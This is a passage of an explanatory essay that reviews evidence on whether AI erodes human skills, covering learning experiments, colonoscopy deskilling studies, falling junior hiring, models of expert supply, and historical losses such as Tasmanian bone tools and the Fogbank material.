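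Taken together, the experiments do not show that AI usually makes people learn less. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) averages the results of 14 other studies and finds a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. In the paper's own experiment, students who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI for one session learned about a quarter more than those without it, judging by their test scores. Students given AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so part of that gain may not be learning. An average like this mostly covers people who use AI to study, so it is weaker evidence about people who watch AI do their job.

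### Do experienced doctors get worse?

Deskilling is harder to test, because few experts would agree to years of random assignment. The most prominent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and box anything suspicious.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using AI in colonoscopies. They counted only the colonoscopies performed without AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a drop of about 60 patients per thousand.

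This is a worrying result, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause. Anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the season, the doctors' workload or the mix of patients, could also have lowered the rate. For example, if doctors found adenomas in 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones, and the share of older patients fell from 40% to 12%, the overall rate would fall from 28% to about 22% with no loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had recorded, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the software arrived. A change in patients' ages is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but a difference they didn't record still could.

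A comparison group of similar hospitals without AI would help show whether the software caused the drop in detection. If detection had fallen just as much there over the same months, the software could hardly be to blame. If it had held steady, the case against the software would be much stronger, but we still would not know whether the doctors had lost the ability to spot adenomas or had become less attentive when working without AI.

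A Norwegian study published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), bears on that last question. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, a somewhat different measure from the one used in the Polish study.

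| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If both results are right, the Polish decline could come from a habit of relying on the software, and that habit could fade when doctors work without it.

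The Norwegian study has no comparison group either, and it can't exclude a small loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which should have made them better, if anything, so an unchanged rate might hide some harm. Three of them did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

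The supply of capable people depends more on how AI affects those who learn with it from the start than on how it affects experts. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without detection software, and those who had trained with it later performed better. But the study was retrospective and included just six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

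### What separates harm from help

The Turkish trial gives the clearest reason to think that effort matters. GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model, and the main difference was whether a pupil could get an answer without working for it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that people who had received AI's help were less persistent and did worse on their own. They contrast AI with a human mentor, who will sometimes put a person's growth ahead of an immediate result.

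But nobody has tested effort directly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that researchers have randomly assigned people to different tools and types of feedback, but have not controlled how hard they think. GPT Tutor also had access to the right answers, unlike GPT Base. Effort is a plausible explanation for the results, but it is still an inference.

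*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) seems to contradict this. In the experiment, 334 university students studied a textbook chapter for an exam. Some had an AI tutor throughout, and some could use it only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could ask it for help at any time did better than those who had to work alone first.

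Incentives may explain the difference. Fischer and colleagues rewarded students for their exam results, so letting the tutor do the thinking could only hurt them. The Turkish pupils earned marks for practice problems that GPT Base could do for them, and the programmers were told to finish quickly. People seem more likely to use AI to learn when they expect to need the knowledge later without it. No trial has compared these incentives directly, but one would be fairly easy to run.

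Feedback also matters, and AI can supply a lot of it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, one of the largest effects in this literature. The people did the work and AI corrected it, which is the reverse of AI writing a program and a junior programmer approving it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial with 165 pupils in which expert human tutors supervised an AI tutor and could rewrite its messages. This keeps an expert in contact with the learner but takes up the expert's time.

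Schools and employers can't use work done with AI to tell which of these things is happening. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proof in which a random half of 153 students got access to an AI system earlier than the rest. Their homework scores were about 2.6 points higher while only they had access. On a midterm exam without AI, they scored an estimated 2.5 points lower than the others, although that difference could be due to chance. Anyone who looked only at the homework would have concluded that the system was working. Regular tests without AI would correct that impression and give students a reason to learn.

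Such tests need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers had to switch platforms and record everyone's screen.

### From one lesson to several generations

Most of these experiments lasted hours or weeks, and the longest lasted two years, but the claim that lost skill is a Great Filter concerns many generations. A small loss in one lesson might disappear by the end of the year, or it might grow because later lessons depend on what the pupil never learned.

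Whether a loss of skill grows from one generation to the next depends on how far teachers' knowledge limits what their pupils can learn, which no trial has measured. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI costs every generation 17% of what it would otherwise have learned. If pupils can still learn from good books and machines whatever their teachers know, skill falls once, to 83% of its old level, and stays there. If pupils instead learn 17% less than their teachers knew, and then become the teachers, skill falls below half after four generations and to about 2% after twenty. The first case is a somewhat less capable society, and only the second resembles a collapse. An experiment on a single group of learners would give the same result in both cases.

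The trials also report averages, but a society may need only a minority of capable people in each field. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, AI improved scores in the middle of the range and left the highest and lowest largely unchanged. The strongest pupils in Sierra Leone gained most. If able and curious people keep learning, a profession could survive a decline in average skill. But none of these studies followed its best learners into work, so we don't know whether they became experts or found employers with work for beginners.

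The trials also used older AI than people use now. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish practice problems wrong, so pupils who noticed had a reason to check its work. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which makes them more useful for teaching but also gives people less reason to learn. To find out which effect is stronger over time, researchers would have to follow people who trained with AI until they were training others, then test those they trained without it.

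## Are fewer beginners being hired and trained?

Even students who have learned their subject well need an employer to give them beginner's work, and employers in several countries now offer less of it. According to Fortune (2026), early-career workers' share of new hires is 8 to 11 percentage points lower than in 2019 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The number of entry-level hires has fallen by 14% to 29%, depending on the country. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* cites surveys in which a majority of recent graduates find the job market hard and believe that AI is removing entry-level jobs in their field. They may be right, but economists disagree about how much of the fall AI has caused.

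### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The August 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and runs to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by how far a language model could take over their tasks, divided them into fifths, and compared the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

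Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The more exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, so the cause is probably not something that hurt those occupations as a whole. The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than other young workers. This is the pattern to expect if AI does the work that firms used to give beginners.

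Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand Claude the whole task, and did not fall in the same way where they mostly use Claude to help them do it themselves.

Other parts of the paper make the result less certain. Jobs that AI can do are mostly jobs for graduates, so anything that harmed young graduates in general, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, would also reduce young people's employment in exposed jobs. In the researchers' preferred sample, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to 9 points. In a second sample, it shrank from 19 points to 6, which was not statistically significant.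 But this adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

The gap between 2022 and 2024 is also much smaller in a national survey, at only 2 points in the American Community Survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with about 13 in the ADP records. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew faster in the exposed jobs, according to the survey. Some beginners may have moved to employers that ADP's sample covers poorly and still be learning the same skills, as a trainee accountant does after joining a hospital instead of an accounting firm.

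Government records show a pattern similar to ADP's. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) compared industries within each state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker attributes most of that to a drop in hiring.

### Firms that adopt AI

An occupation can be exposed to AI even if nobody in it uses AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) therefore compares firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. It uses online résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

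Junior employment followed the same path from 2015 to 2022 in firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. It then fell in the adopting firms, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than in the other firms, according to the May 2026 version of the paper. Senior employment showed no break in trend. Junior employment fell most steeply in the occupations most exposed to AI, and adopting firms also began to omit tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior staff.

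Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in many ways, and they are much larger on average. Hosseini and Lichtinger addressed part of this problem by comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm, so that a bad year for the whole firm would not affect the result. The drop was again about 9%. Something other than AI could still explain the drop if it affected only juniors, and only at the kind of firm that adopts AI.

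The early start of the decline is harder to explain, because junior employment began to fall in the first months of 2023, when few firms were using the new tools much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, but could not directly test, that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If so, firms that expected too much of AI may start hiring beginners again.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

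American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, mostly involve work that AI can't do. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this sensitivity, the gap hardly changed. Tucker estimates that rising rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, but not the sudden drop in hiring at the start. Rates have since begun to fall, while the shortfall has kept growing.

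Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for having hired too many people. *Class of 2026* (2026), a report from the American think tank EPI, found that employment in the industry grew sharply in the early 2020s and has softened since. Another cause, according to the report, is a low rate of hiring across the economy, which hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one.

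The ADP records do show a pandemic boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30 points. A return to normal can explain only the first 13 points of that fall. The pattern also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations, so over-hiring by technology firms can't be the whole explanation.

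Remote work is a more serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners are harder to supervise from a distance and learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so a firm whose staff work from home has reason to prefer experienced people. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the four countries where the junior share has fallen. Jobs that people can do from home are largely the same ones that AI can do. The rankings of occupations by the two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

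Remote work and AI each predict the fall in junior hiring when measured separately. When Lambert and Schindler put both into the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar firms that had not. By 2025, the junior share of new hires among financial analysts had fallen by about five percentage points relative to carpenters, who can't work from home.

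*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a Forked Lightning newsletter post about the paper, points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused the early part of it. The post's title suggests that remote work and AI could both have contributed, because once a firm has split office work into pieces that people can do alone at home, it can more easily give some of those pieces to AI.

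We can separate the effects of AI and remote work by looking at jobs where only one of them applies. Bank tellers and receptionists can't work from home, but AI can do much of their work. Therapists can see clients by video, but AI has less effect on their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among occupations people can't do from home, young people's employment still grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could on the ADP records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires.

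The answer depends on the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and judged who was junior from each person's position and work history, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and judged by age. Neither choice is obviously better, and the dispute is unresolved.

How long the fall in hiring lasts probably depends on whether remote work or AI is the main cause. The shift to remote work happened once, and firms can learn to train people at a distance or bring them into the office. AI keeps improving, so if it is the main cause, the fall is more likely to continue.

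### A quarter of workplaces

AI can't have replaced many beginners in workplaces that don't use it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25% of American workplaces now use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. If only a quarter of the young people in exposed occupations worked somewhere that used AI, and all other workplaces hired as before, the workplaces with AI would need to employ 76% fewer young people in those jobs to produce an overall shortfall of 19%. If the share were 60%, they would need to employ 32% fewer. Even 32% is far more than the 9% that Hosseini and Lichtinger found.

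This calculation understates how much of the decline AI could explain, because large workplaces are more likely to use AI and employ more people, and ADP's sample leans towards large firms. Employees also use AI without telling anyone, and a firm may stop hiring before it adopts AI. But the same problem appears in the résumé data. The adopting firms have about 16% of the jobs, so if junior jobs are distributed the same way, a 9% drop at those firms removes only about 1.4% of all junior jobs. To account for most of the national decline, AI would also need to have had a large effect on junior jobs at other firms.

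Layoff counts don't help much, because a company that stops advertising for trainees adds nothing to them. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 job cuts that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The monthly figures also vary widely. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

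Some studies find no sign of harm. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a monthly government survey to see how the class of 2026 did in its first summer. Graduates aged 22 to 25 were not significantly more likely to be unemployed than in earlier summers, with or without a comparison to older graduates and to young people without a degree. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but had not started looking. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

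Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of who uses AI to official employment records. They found little effect on earnings or working hours two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Lambert and Schindler.

These results rule out an employment disaster more convincingly than they rule out a training problem. A graduate who hoped to become an analyst but now works in a café counts as employed, even though she isn't learning to be an analyst. So the unemployment rate can stay flat while fewer people enter occupations that would have taught them a skill. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to record which jobs the graduates took and what those jobs taught them.

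### Living on borrowed expertise

*Borrowed expertise*, an essay published in July 2026 by the American think tank Brookings, argues that a shortage of experts is already on its way. Today's experts get good results from AI because they learned their jobs without it, so they know what to ask and can tell when a confident answer is wrong. As they retire, the essay argues, the people replacing them will have let AI do the work that builds this judgement, so the current productivity gains will not last.

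The essay combines measurements with projections, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

| Step in the argument | Support for it |
|---|---|
| AI helps beginners with routine work | Measured: a 34% gain in productivity among novice and low-skilled customer-service agents |
| AI misleads people on tasks it can't do | Measured: consultants did about 19 percentage points worse on one such task when they used AI |
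| Firms are hiring fewer juniors | Measured, but the cause is in dispute |
| The senior staff of the 2040s will have poorer judgement | Projected |
| There will be fewer major breakthroughs | Projected, partly from an experiment in which stories written with AI's help were about 10% less varied |

The first measurement seems to count against the essay, because the most experienced agents gained very little from AI. Brookings replies that the AI had learned from the company's best agents and was passing their knowledge on to novices. That is a good answer, but it also means that some of those agents' expertise is now in the software and will remain there after they retire.

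The consultants' mistakes support the claim that people need to know when AI is wrong. But the study compared people who used AI with people who didn't, so it doesn't show that consultants trained without AI would have noticed the errors. To test the central claim, researchers would need to give the same faulty advice to two equally experienced groups, one trained with AI and one without.

The Brookings essay accepts that AI could be an excellent tutor but argues that hardly anyone uses it that way, because companies sell answers and students want them. The argument rests partly on what the author, a university professor, has seen in class. It fits the Tennessee pupils who rarely opened their AI tutor. The essay also claims that no commercial model offers "productive struggle", but the version of Gemini that asked pupils in Sierra Leone guiding questions comes close.

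The forecast for the 2040s also assumes that AI will still need expert supervision on new and difficult problems. If AI needs less supervision, weaker human judgement would harm productivity less, but society would depend on AI even more. The essay is most convincing on the incentive problem that Becker identified, in which each firm hopes to hire experts that others have trained.

### When fewer juniors is not a loss

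A fall in junior jobs would mean fewer future experts if each junior were as likely to become an expert as before. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, built a model in which that likelihood can change. Suppose a share d of experts leaves each year, a share s of juniors stays, and a share q of juniors learns enough to become experts. The number of experts is steady when those who leave equal those who qualify:

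d × experts = s × q × juniors

If 3.3 of a profession's 100 experts leave each year, 95% of juniors stay, and 10% of those learn enough in a year to become experts, the profession needs 35 juniors to replace the experts who leave. If AI doubles the speed of learning, so that 20% learn enough in a year, about 18 juniors are enough. If AI halves the speed of learning because it does the work juniors would have learned from, the profession needs 70. A fall from 35 juniors to 18 could therefore be harmless or could cut the supply of new experts to a quarter, depending on how fast people learn, which payroll records don't measure.

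The model also shows how a hiring freeze can end by itself. If AI makes everyone more productive without changing how fast they learn, firms need fewer workers at first and save money by taking on almost no juniors. As experts retire, firms need juniors again. The table continues the example, with one expert doing the work of two juniors, a fixed amount of work, and AI raising everyone's output by 20%.

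| Years after AI arrives | Experts | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 35 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 97 | 3 |
| 5 | 88 | 20 |
| 10 | 85 | 26 |
| Long run | 83 | 29 |

In the long run, the profession has as many juniors for each expert as before, although anyone who looked only at the first year would think it was dying. Friebel and colleagues find that when the change is large enough, hiring swings between freezes and surges before it settles. People who look for a first job during a freeze become a "lost cohort", while those who come next benefit from the shortage of experts.

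This is some reassurance, but it comes from a model in which AI makes workers faster and never does the work without them. In that model, juniors are always useful for something, so firms have a reason to hire them again. If AI can do everything a beginner can do, firms lose that reason, and junior hiring no longer recovers automatically.

Training could also move out of firms. A simulator can give a trainee engineer a power failure every morning, whereas she might wait years for a real one. Universities could teach students until they are more useful than AI, as Rayo recommends, and AI tutors could provide some of the practice. Knowledge of a firm's clients, equipment and past mistakes would be harder to replace, and Brookings argues that nobody can acquire it from outside.

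If training had successfully moved elsewhere, junior jobs would fall but the number of people qualifying each year would not. New entrants would do as well as earlier ones on the same professional examinations, without AI, and would take no longer to be ready to work unsupervised. As many of them would later hold senior posts at 35 or 40 as in earlier groups. If training had stopped, fewer people would qualify, employers would take longer to fill senior posts, and the average age of experts would rise. People who were 22 when ChatGPT appeared will not be 37 until 2037, so examination results are the first evidence to watch.

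### Getting firms to train people

Some employers already think cutting junior jobs is a mistake. Friebel and colleagues quote Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud-computing business, who called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" because in ten years nobody would have learned anything. But a firm that agrees with Garman still has to pay for training whose benefits may go to a rival.

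Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, urge software companies to give junior engineers supervised training. Teaching would become part of a senior engineer's job instead of something that happens when a beginner's work needs correcting. The proposal addresses the right problem, since a junior who only approves AI's code gets little practice at finding faults. A company could test the training by offering it to a random half of its new engineers and, two years later, asking all of them to repair a faulty program without AI.

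A simpler remedy, bringing beginners together with their colleagues in person, has already been tested. Lambert and Schindler cite experiments by Aksoy and colleagues. In one, staff at a fully remote firm who had started with in-person training were later more productive and less likely to leave. In another, one day a month in the office raised productivity and led workers to talk more with their managers. If remote work caused much of the fall in junior hiring, cheap changes like these could reverse some of it.

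They would do less if AI is the main cause, because a firm with no work for a beginner gains little from bringing one into the office. Brookings leaves that problem to industry associations, professional licensing bodies and governments, since no single firm can solve it. A licensing body could, for example, require every large firm to train a certain number of people or pay into a fund for those that do. Firms could then no longer save money by leaving training to their rivals, but someone would still have to find work that trainees could learn from.

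## Have societies lost skills before, and did they recover them?

If fewer people train as engineers or doctors, some professional knowledge may be lost. To count as a Great Filter, the loss would have to last hundreds of millions of years. No historical record covers that much time, but archaeologists have studied a possible loss of skill in Tasmania that lasted several thousand years, and the United States has had to recover industrial skills that lapsed within living memory.

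### Too few people to learn from

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas flooded the route between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, cutting the Tasmanians off from everyone else until Europeans arrived. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that by then they had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes.

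The Tasmanians may never have had some of these things, but they did once make bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from about 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear around the same time, and the Tasmanians who met Europeans were disgusted by the idea of eating fish.

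Henrich's explanation is that the island had too few people to learn from. Suppose each generation has N learners, who all copy the most skilled person. Copying is difficult, so a typical learner falls short of that person by an amount a. Learners' results also vary, with a spread b, and a few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. The average skill then changes in each generation by

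−a + b(0.577 + ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the curve Henrich assumes for learners' results. A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional for the next generation to copy. The table compares a hard skill, for which a is eight times b, with an easier one, for which it is five times b.

| Learners | Change per generation, hard skill | Change per generation, easier skill |
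|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +0.9b | +3.9b |
| 1,670 | 0 | +3.0b |
| 500 | −1.2b | +1.8b |
| 50 | −3.5b | −0.5b |

The hard skill improves with more than about 1,670 learners and declines with fewer. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a given skill. With 1,000 learners, skills decline if their a is more than about 7.5 times b, while easier skills keep improving. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared.

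In Henrich's model, inventors can't reverse the decline. A gifted Tasmanian might work out how to make a good fishing net, but the next generation would copy it a little worse, and the one after that worse still. People could reinvent the net many times without it ever becoming common. The loss lasts as long as the group stays small and isolated, so it is much closer to a permanent loss than to an ordinary setback.

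### Did Tasmania really happen like that?

Some archaeologists doubt that the Tasmanians lost much. Bassett suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replied that seal bones continue in the later layers while fish bones do not, and that his argument for a loss of skills does not depend on fishing.

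Others think the Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons. Vanderwal argued that grease and ochre might protect the skin from cold and wet better than clothing, and Allen argued that seals and seabirds made fishing unnecessary. Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where the climate was at least as harsh and people hunted similar animals. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes. Their population was at least twice as large, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it hard to explain the Tasmanian losses by climate, but the two places may differ in many ways besides the number of learners.

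In 2016, Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued that models like Henrich's link population size to skill only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Henrich and several co-authors replied that these critics had ignored findings that link population size to language complexity and rates of innovation. Such findings support the general idea, but they don't show that it explains Tasmania.

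The result also depends on whom people copy. In small societies, children may learn crafts mainly from their parents, who are usually not the best practitioners. Henrich adds this to the model and finds that it slows the change in skill but does not change the threshold. However, the adjusted formula assumes that children copy their parents without any loss. If they lose as much as other learners do, and half of all learning is from parents, the threshold for the hard skill rises from 1,670 learners to nearly three million. Hunter-gatherer societies were far smaller than that, and many had complicated tools, so this version predicts much more loss than occurred.

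The Tasmanian evidence suggests that a small society can go without useful techniques for thousands of years, but researchers still dispute the cause.

Henrich's formula can be applied to AI, though his paper is not about it. Because the number of learners enters only as a logarithm, a large profession can lose most of its learners and still keep fairly hard skills. A profession with 100,000 learners can sustain a skill for which a is about 12 times b, and one with 10,000 can sustain a skill for which a is about 10 times b. Worse training would do more damage than losing learners. If learners all took the same answers from the same AI, their results might vary less, which would lower b. Halving b would raise the threshold for the hard skill in the table from 1,670 learners to about five million. If AI tutors instead improved teaching enough to reduce a by a quarter, the threshold would fall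 from 1,670 to about 230.

### The impurity that mattered

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. The factory that made it closed around 1990. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's auditors, found that the NNSA had kept few records of how to make it and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained.

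The NNSA denied having forgotten anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blamed the usual difficulties of starting a complex new production line but conceded that the retirements had made them worse.

A Los Alamos article from the same year suggests that the agency had lost something important, even if it still had a recipe. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts that engineers reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new factory produced a purer Fogbank than the old one had. But the warhead needed one of the impurities. Nobody had documented this, and someone repeating the old routine would have got the right result without knowing why. The engineers had to discover that the impurity was needed and change the process to put it back.

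The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. The NNSA overspent by $69 million: $22 million on fixing the Fogbank, $23 million on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay. The total was about 2% of the programme's estimated cost that year. Poor management caused some of the overspending. According to GAO, the new factory opened a year late and the agency made too little use of the pilot plant. The NNSA had also shelved a substitute in 2000 because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

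Recovering a lost skill can take years even when detailed records survive. The United States lost its ability to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, when the Rocky Flats plant closed in 1989. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2008) says that Los Alamos National Laboratory received instructions in 1996 to restore it. In April 2003, the laboratory delivered its first pit that met stockpile requirements, according to its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2003). Yet Rocky Flats had left hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings, which Coggeshall describes in *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (2020).

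### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

A few years before the Fogbank programme began, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a whole technology could lapse in this way. They claimed that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them, and nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented" even though the physics would still be in textbooks. MacKenzie (1996) suggests in *Knowing Machines* that a gap of two generations might be long enough for this to happen.

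Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* includes interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, and the history of countries that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out that Soviet scientists still needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on it.

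These delays are only modest evidence that tacit knowledge matters, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. They are better evidence that recovery is possible. People who have lost all the tacit knowledge of a technology are, at worst, in the position of its inventors, who also had nobody to teach them, and unlike the inventors they know that it can be made to work. If reinventing the bomb takes as long as inventing it did, a society that had lost the skill would recover it within a few years of deciding to try.

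MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nuclear weapons could not be completely uninvented. A new team could learn from the records of earlier programmes how hard the task was, and there might be easier ways to make a crude bomb. Tacit knowledge could also come from civilian nuclear power and other military technology. Similarly, the engineers who recovered Fogbank had never made it, but they worked in an industry full of chemists, machinists and physicists. A society that had also lost those skills would have a much harder task.

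Some people would welcome the loss of the skills needed to build nuclear weapons. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament difficult to reverse.

### Skills that nobody misses

People have also given up many skills because a tool made them unnecessary, usually without much harm. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus answers that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of their own memory, and that they will seem wise without being wise. He was right that people would memorise less, and few today could recite a long epic poem, but societies that write things down know far more than those that relied on memory.

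Pocket calculators raised a similar worry about arithmetic. Many adults would now struggle to do long division on paper, and engineers have stopped using slide rules, but bridges have not become less safe as a result.

These losses did little harm partly because each tool took over only a small part of the work. A reader still has to understand the page and decide whether to believe it. An engineer with a calculator still chooses what to calculate, and should notice an implausible result, such as a footbridge that needs a thousand tonnes of steel. AI can choose the calculation, do it and judge the answer. It can also write the explanation a learner would use to check that answer, so a person may have no independent way to notice a mistake.

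The skills were also easy to get back. An adult who needed long division could learn it from a textbook alone in a few days. Schools still teach it, and enough people understand arithmetic to design new calculators. By contrast, a surgeon or a power-grid engineer needs years of supervised practice, and much of what they learn is not in any textbook.

Many of the skills that AI replaces will be easy to recover, like long division. Programmers who forget the details of an old programming language, for example, can look them up. The precedents are least reassuring about the skills people would need to find faults in AI or manage without it.

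### When there is nobody left to ask

The known losses differ greatly in how long they lasted and what was left to help with recovery.

| Skill | Time without it | What remained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone tools in Tasmania | About 3,500 years | No written records and no contact with outsiders | None before Europeans arrived |
| Canoes in the Banks Islands, in the Pacific | Unknown | Suitable raw materials | Partial by the mid-nineteenth century, with cruder canoes than before |
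| Fogbank | Nearly 20 years | Some records, a pilot plant and a working industry | Complete, about eight years after the programme began |
| Plutonium pits | About 14 years | Extensive records and a working industry | First acceptable pit after seven years |

All of these losses were local or narrow. People on the mainland kept making bone tools while Tasmanians went without them, and a single boatload of mainlanders could have taught the skill again. If AI ended the training of experts everywhere, no outsiders would be left to reteach their skills. But a worldwide loss is also harder to bring about, because one country that kept training its engineers could teach everyone else's. Whether any group would keep up such training despite AI is a separate question.

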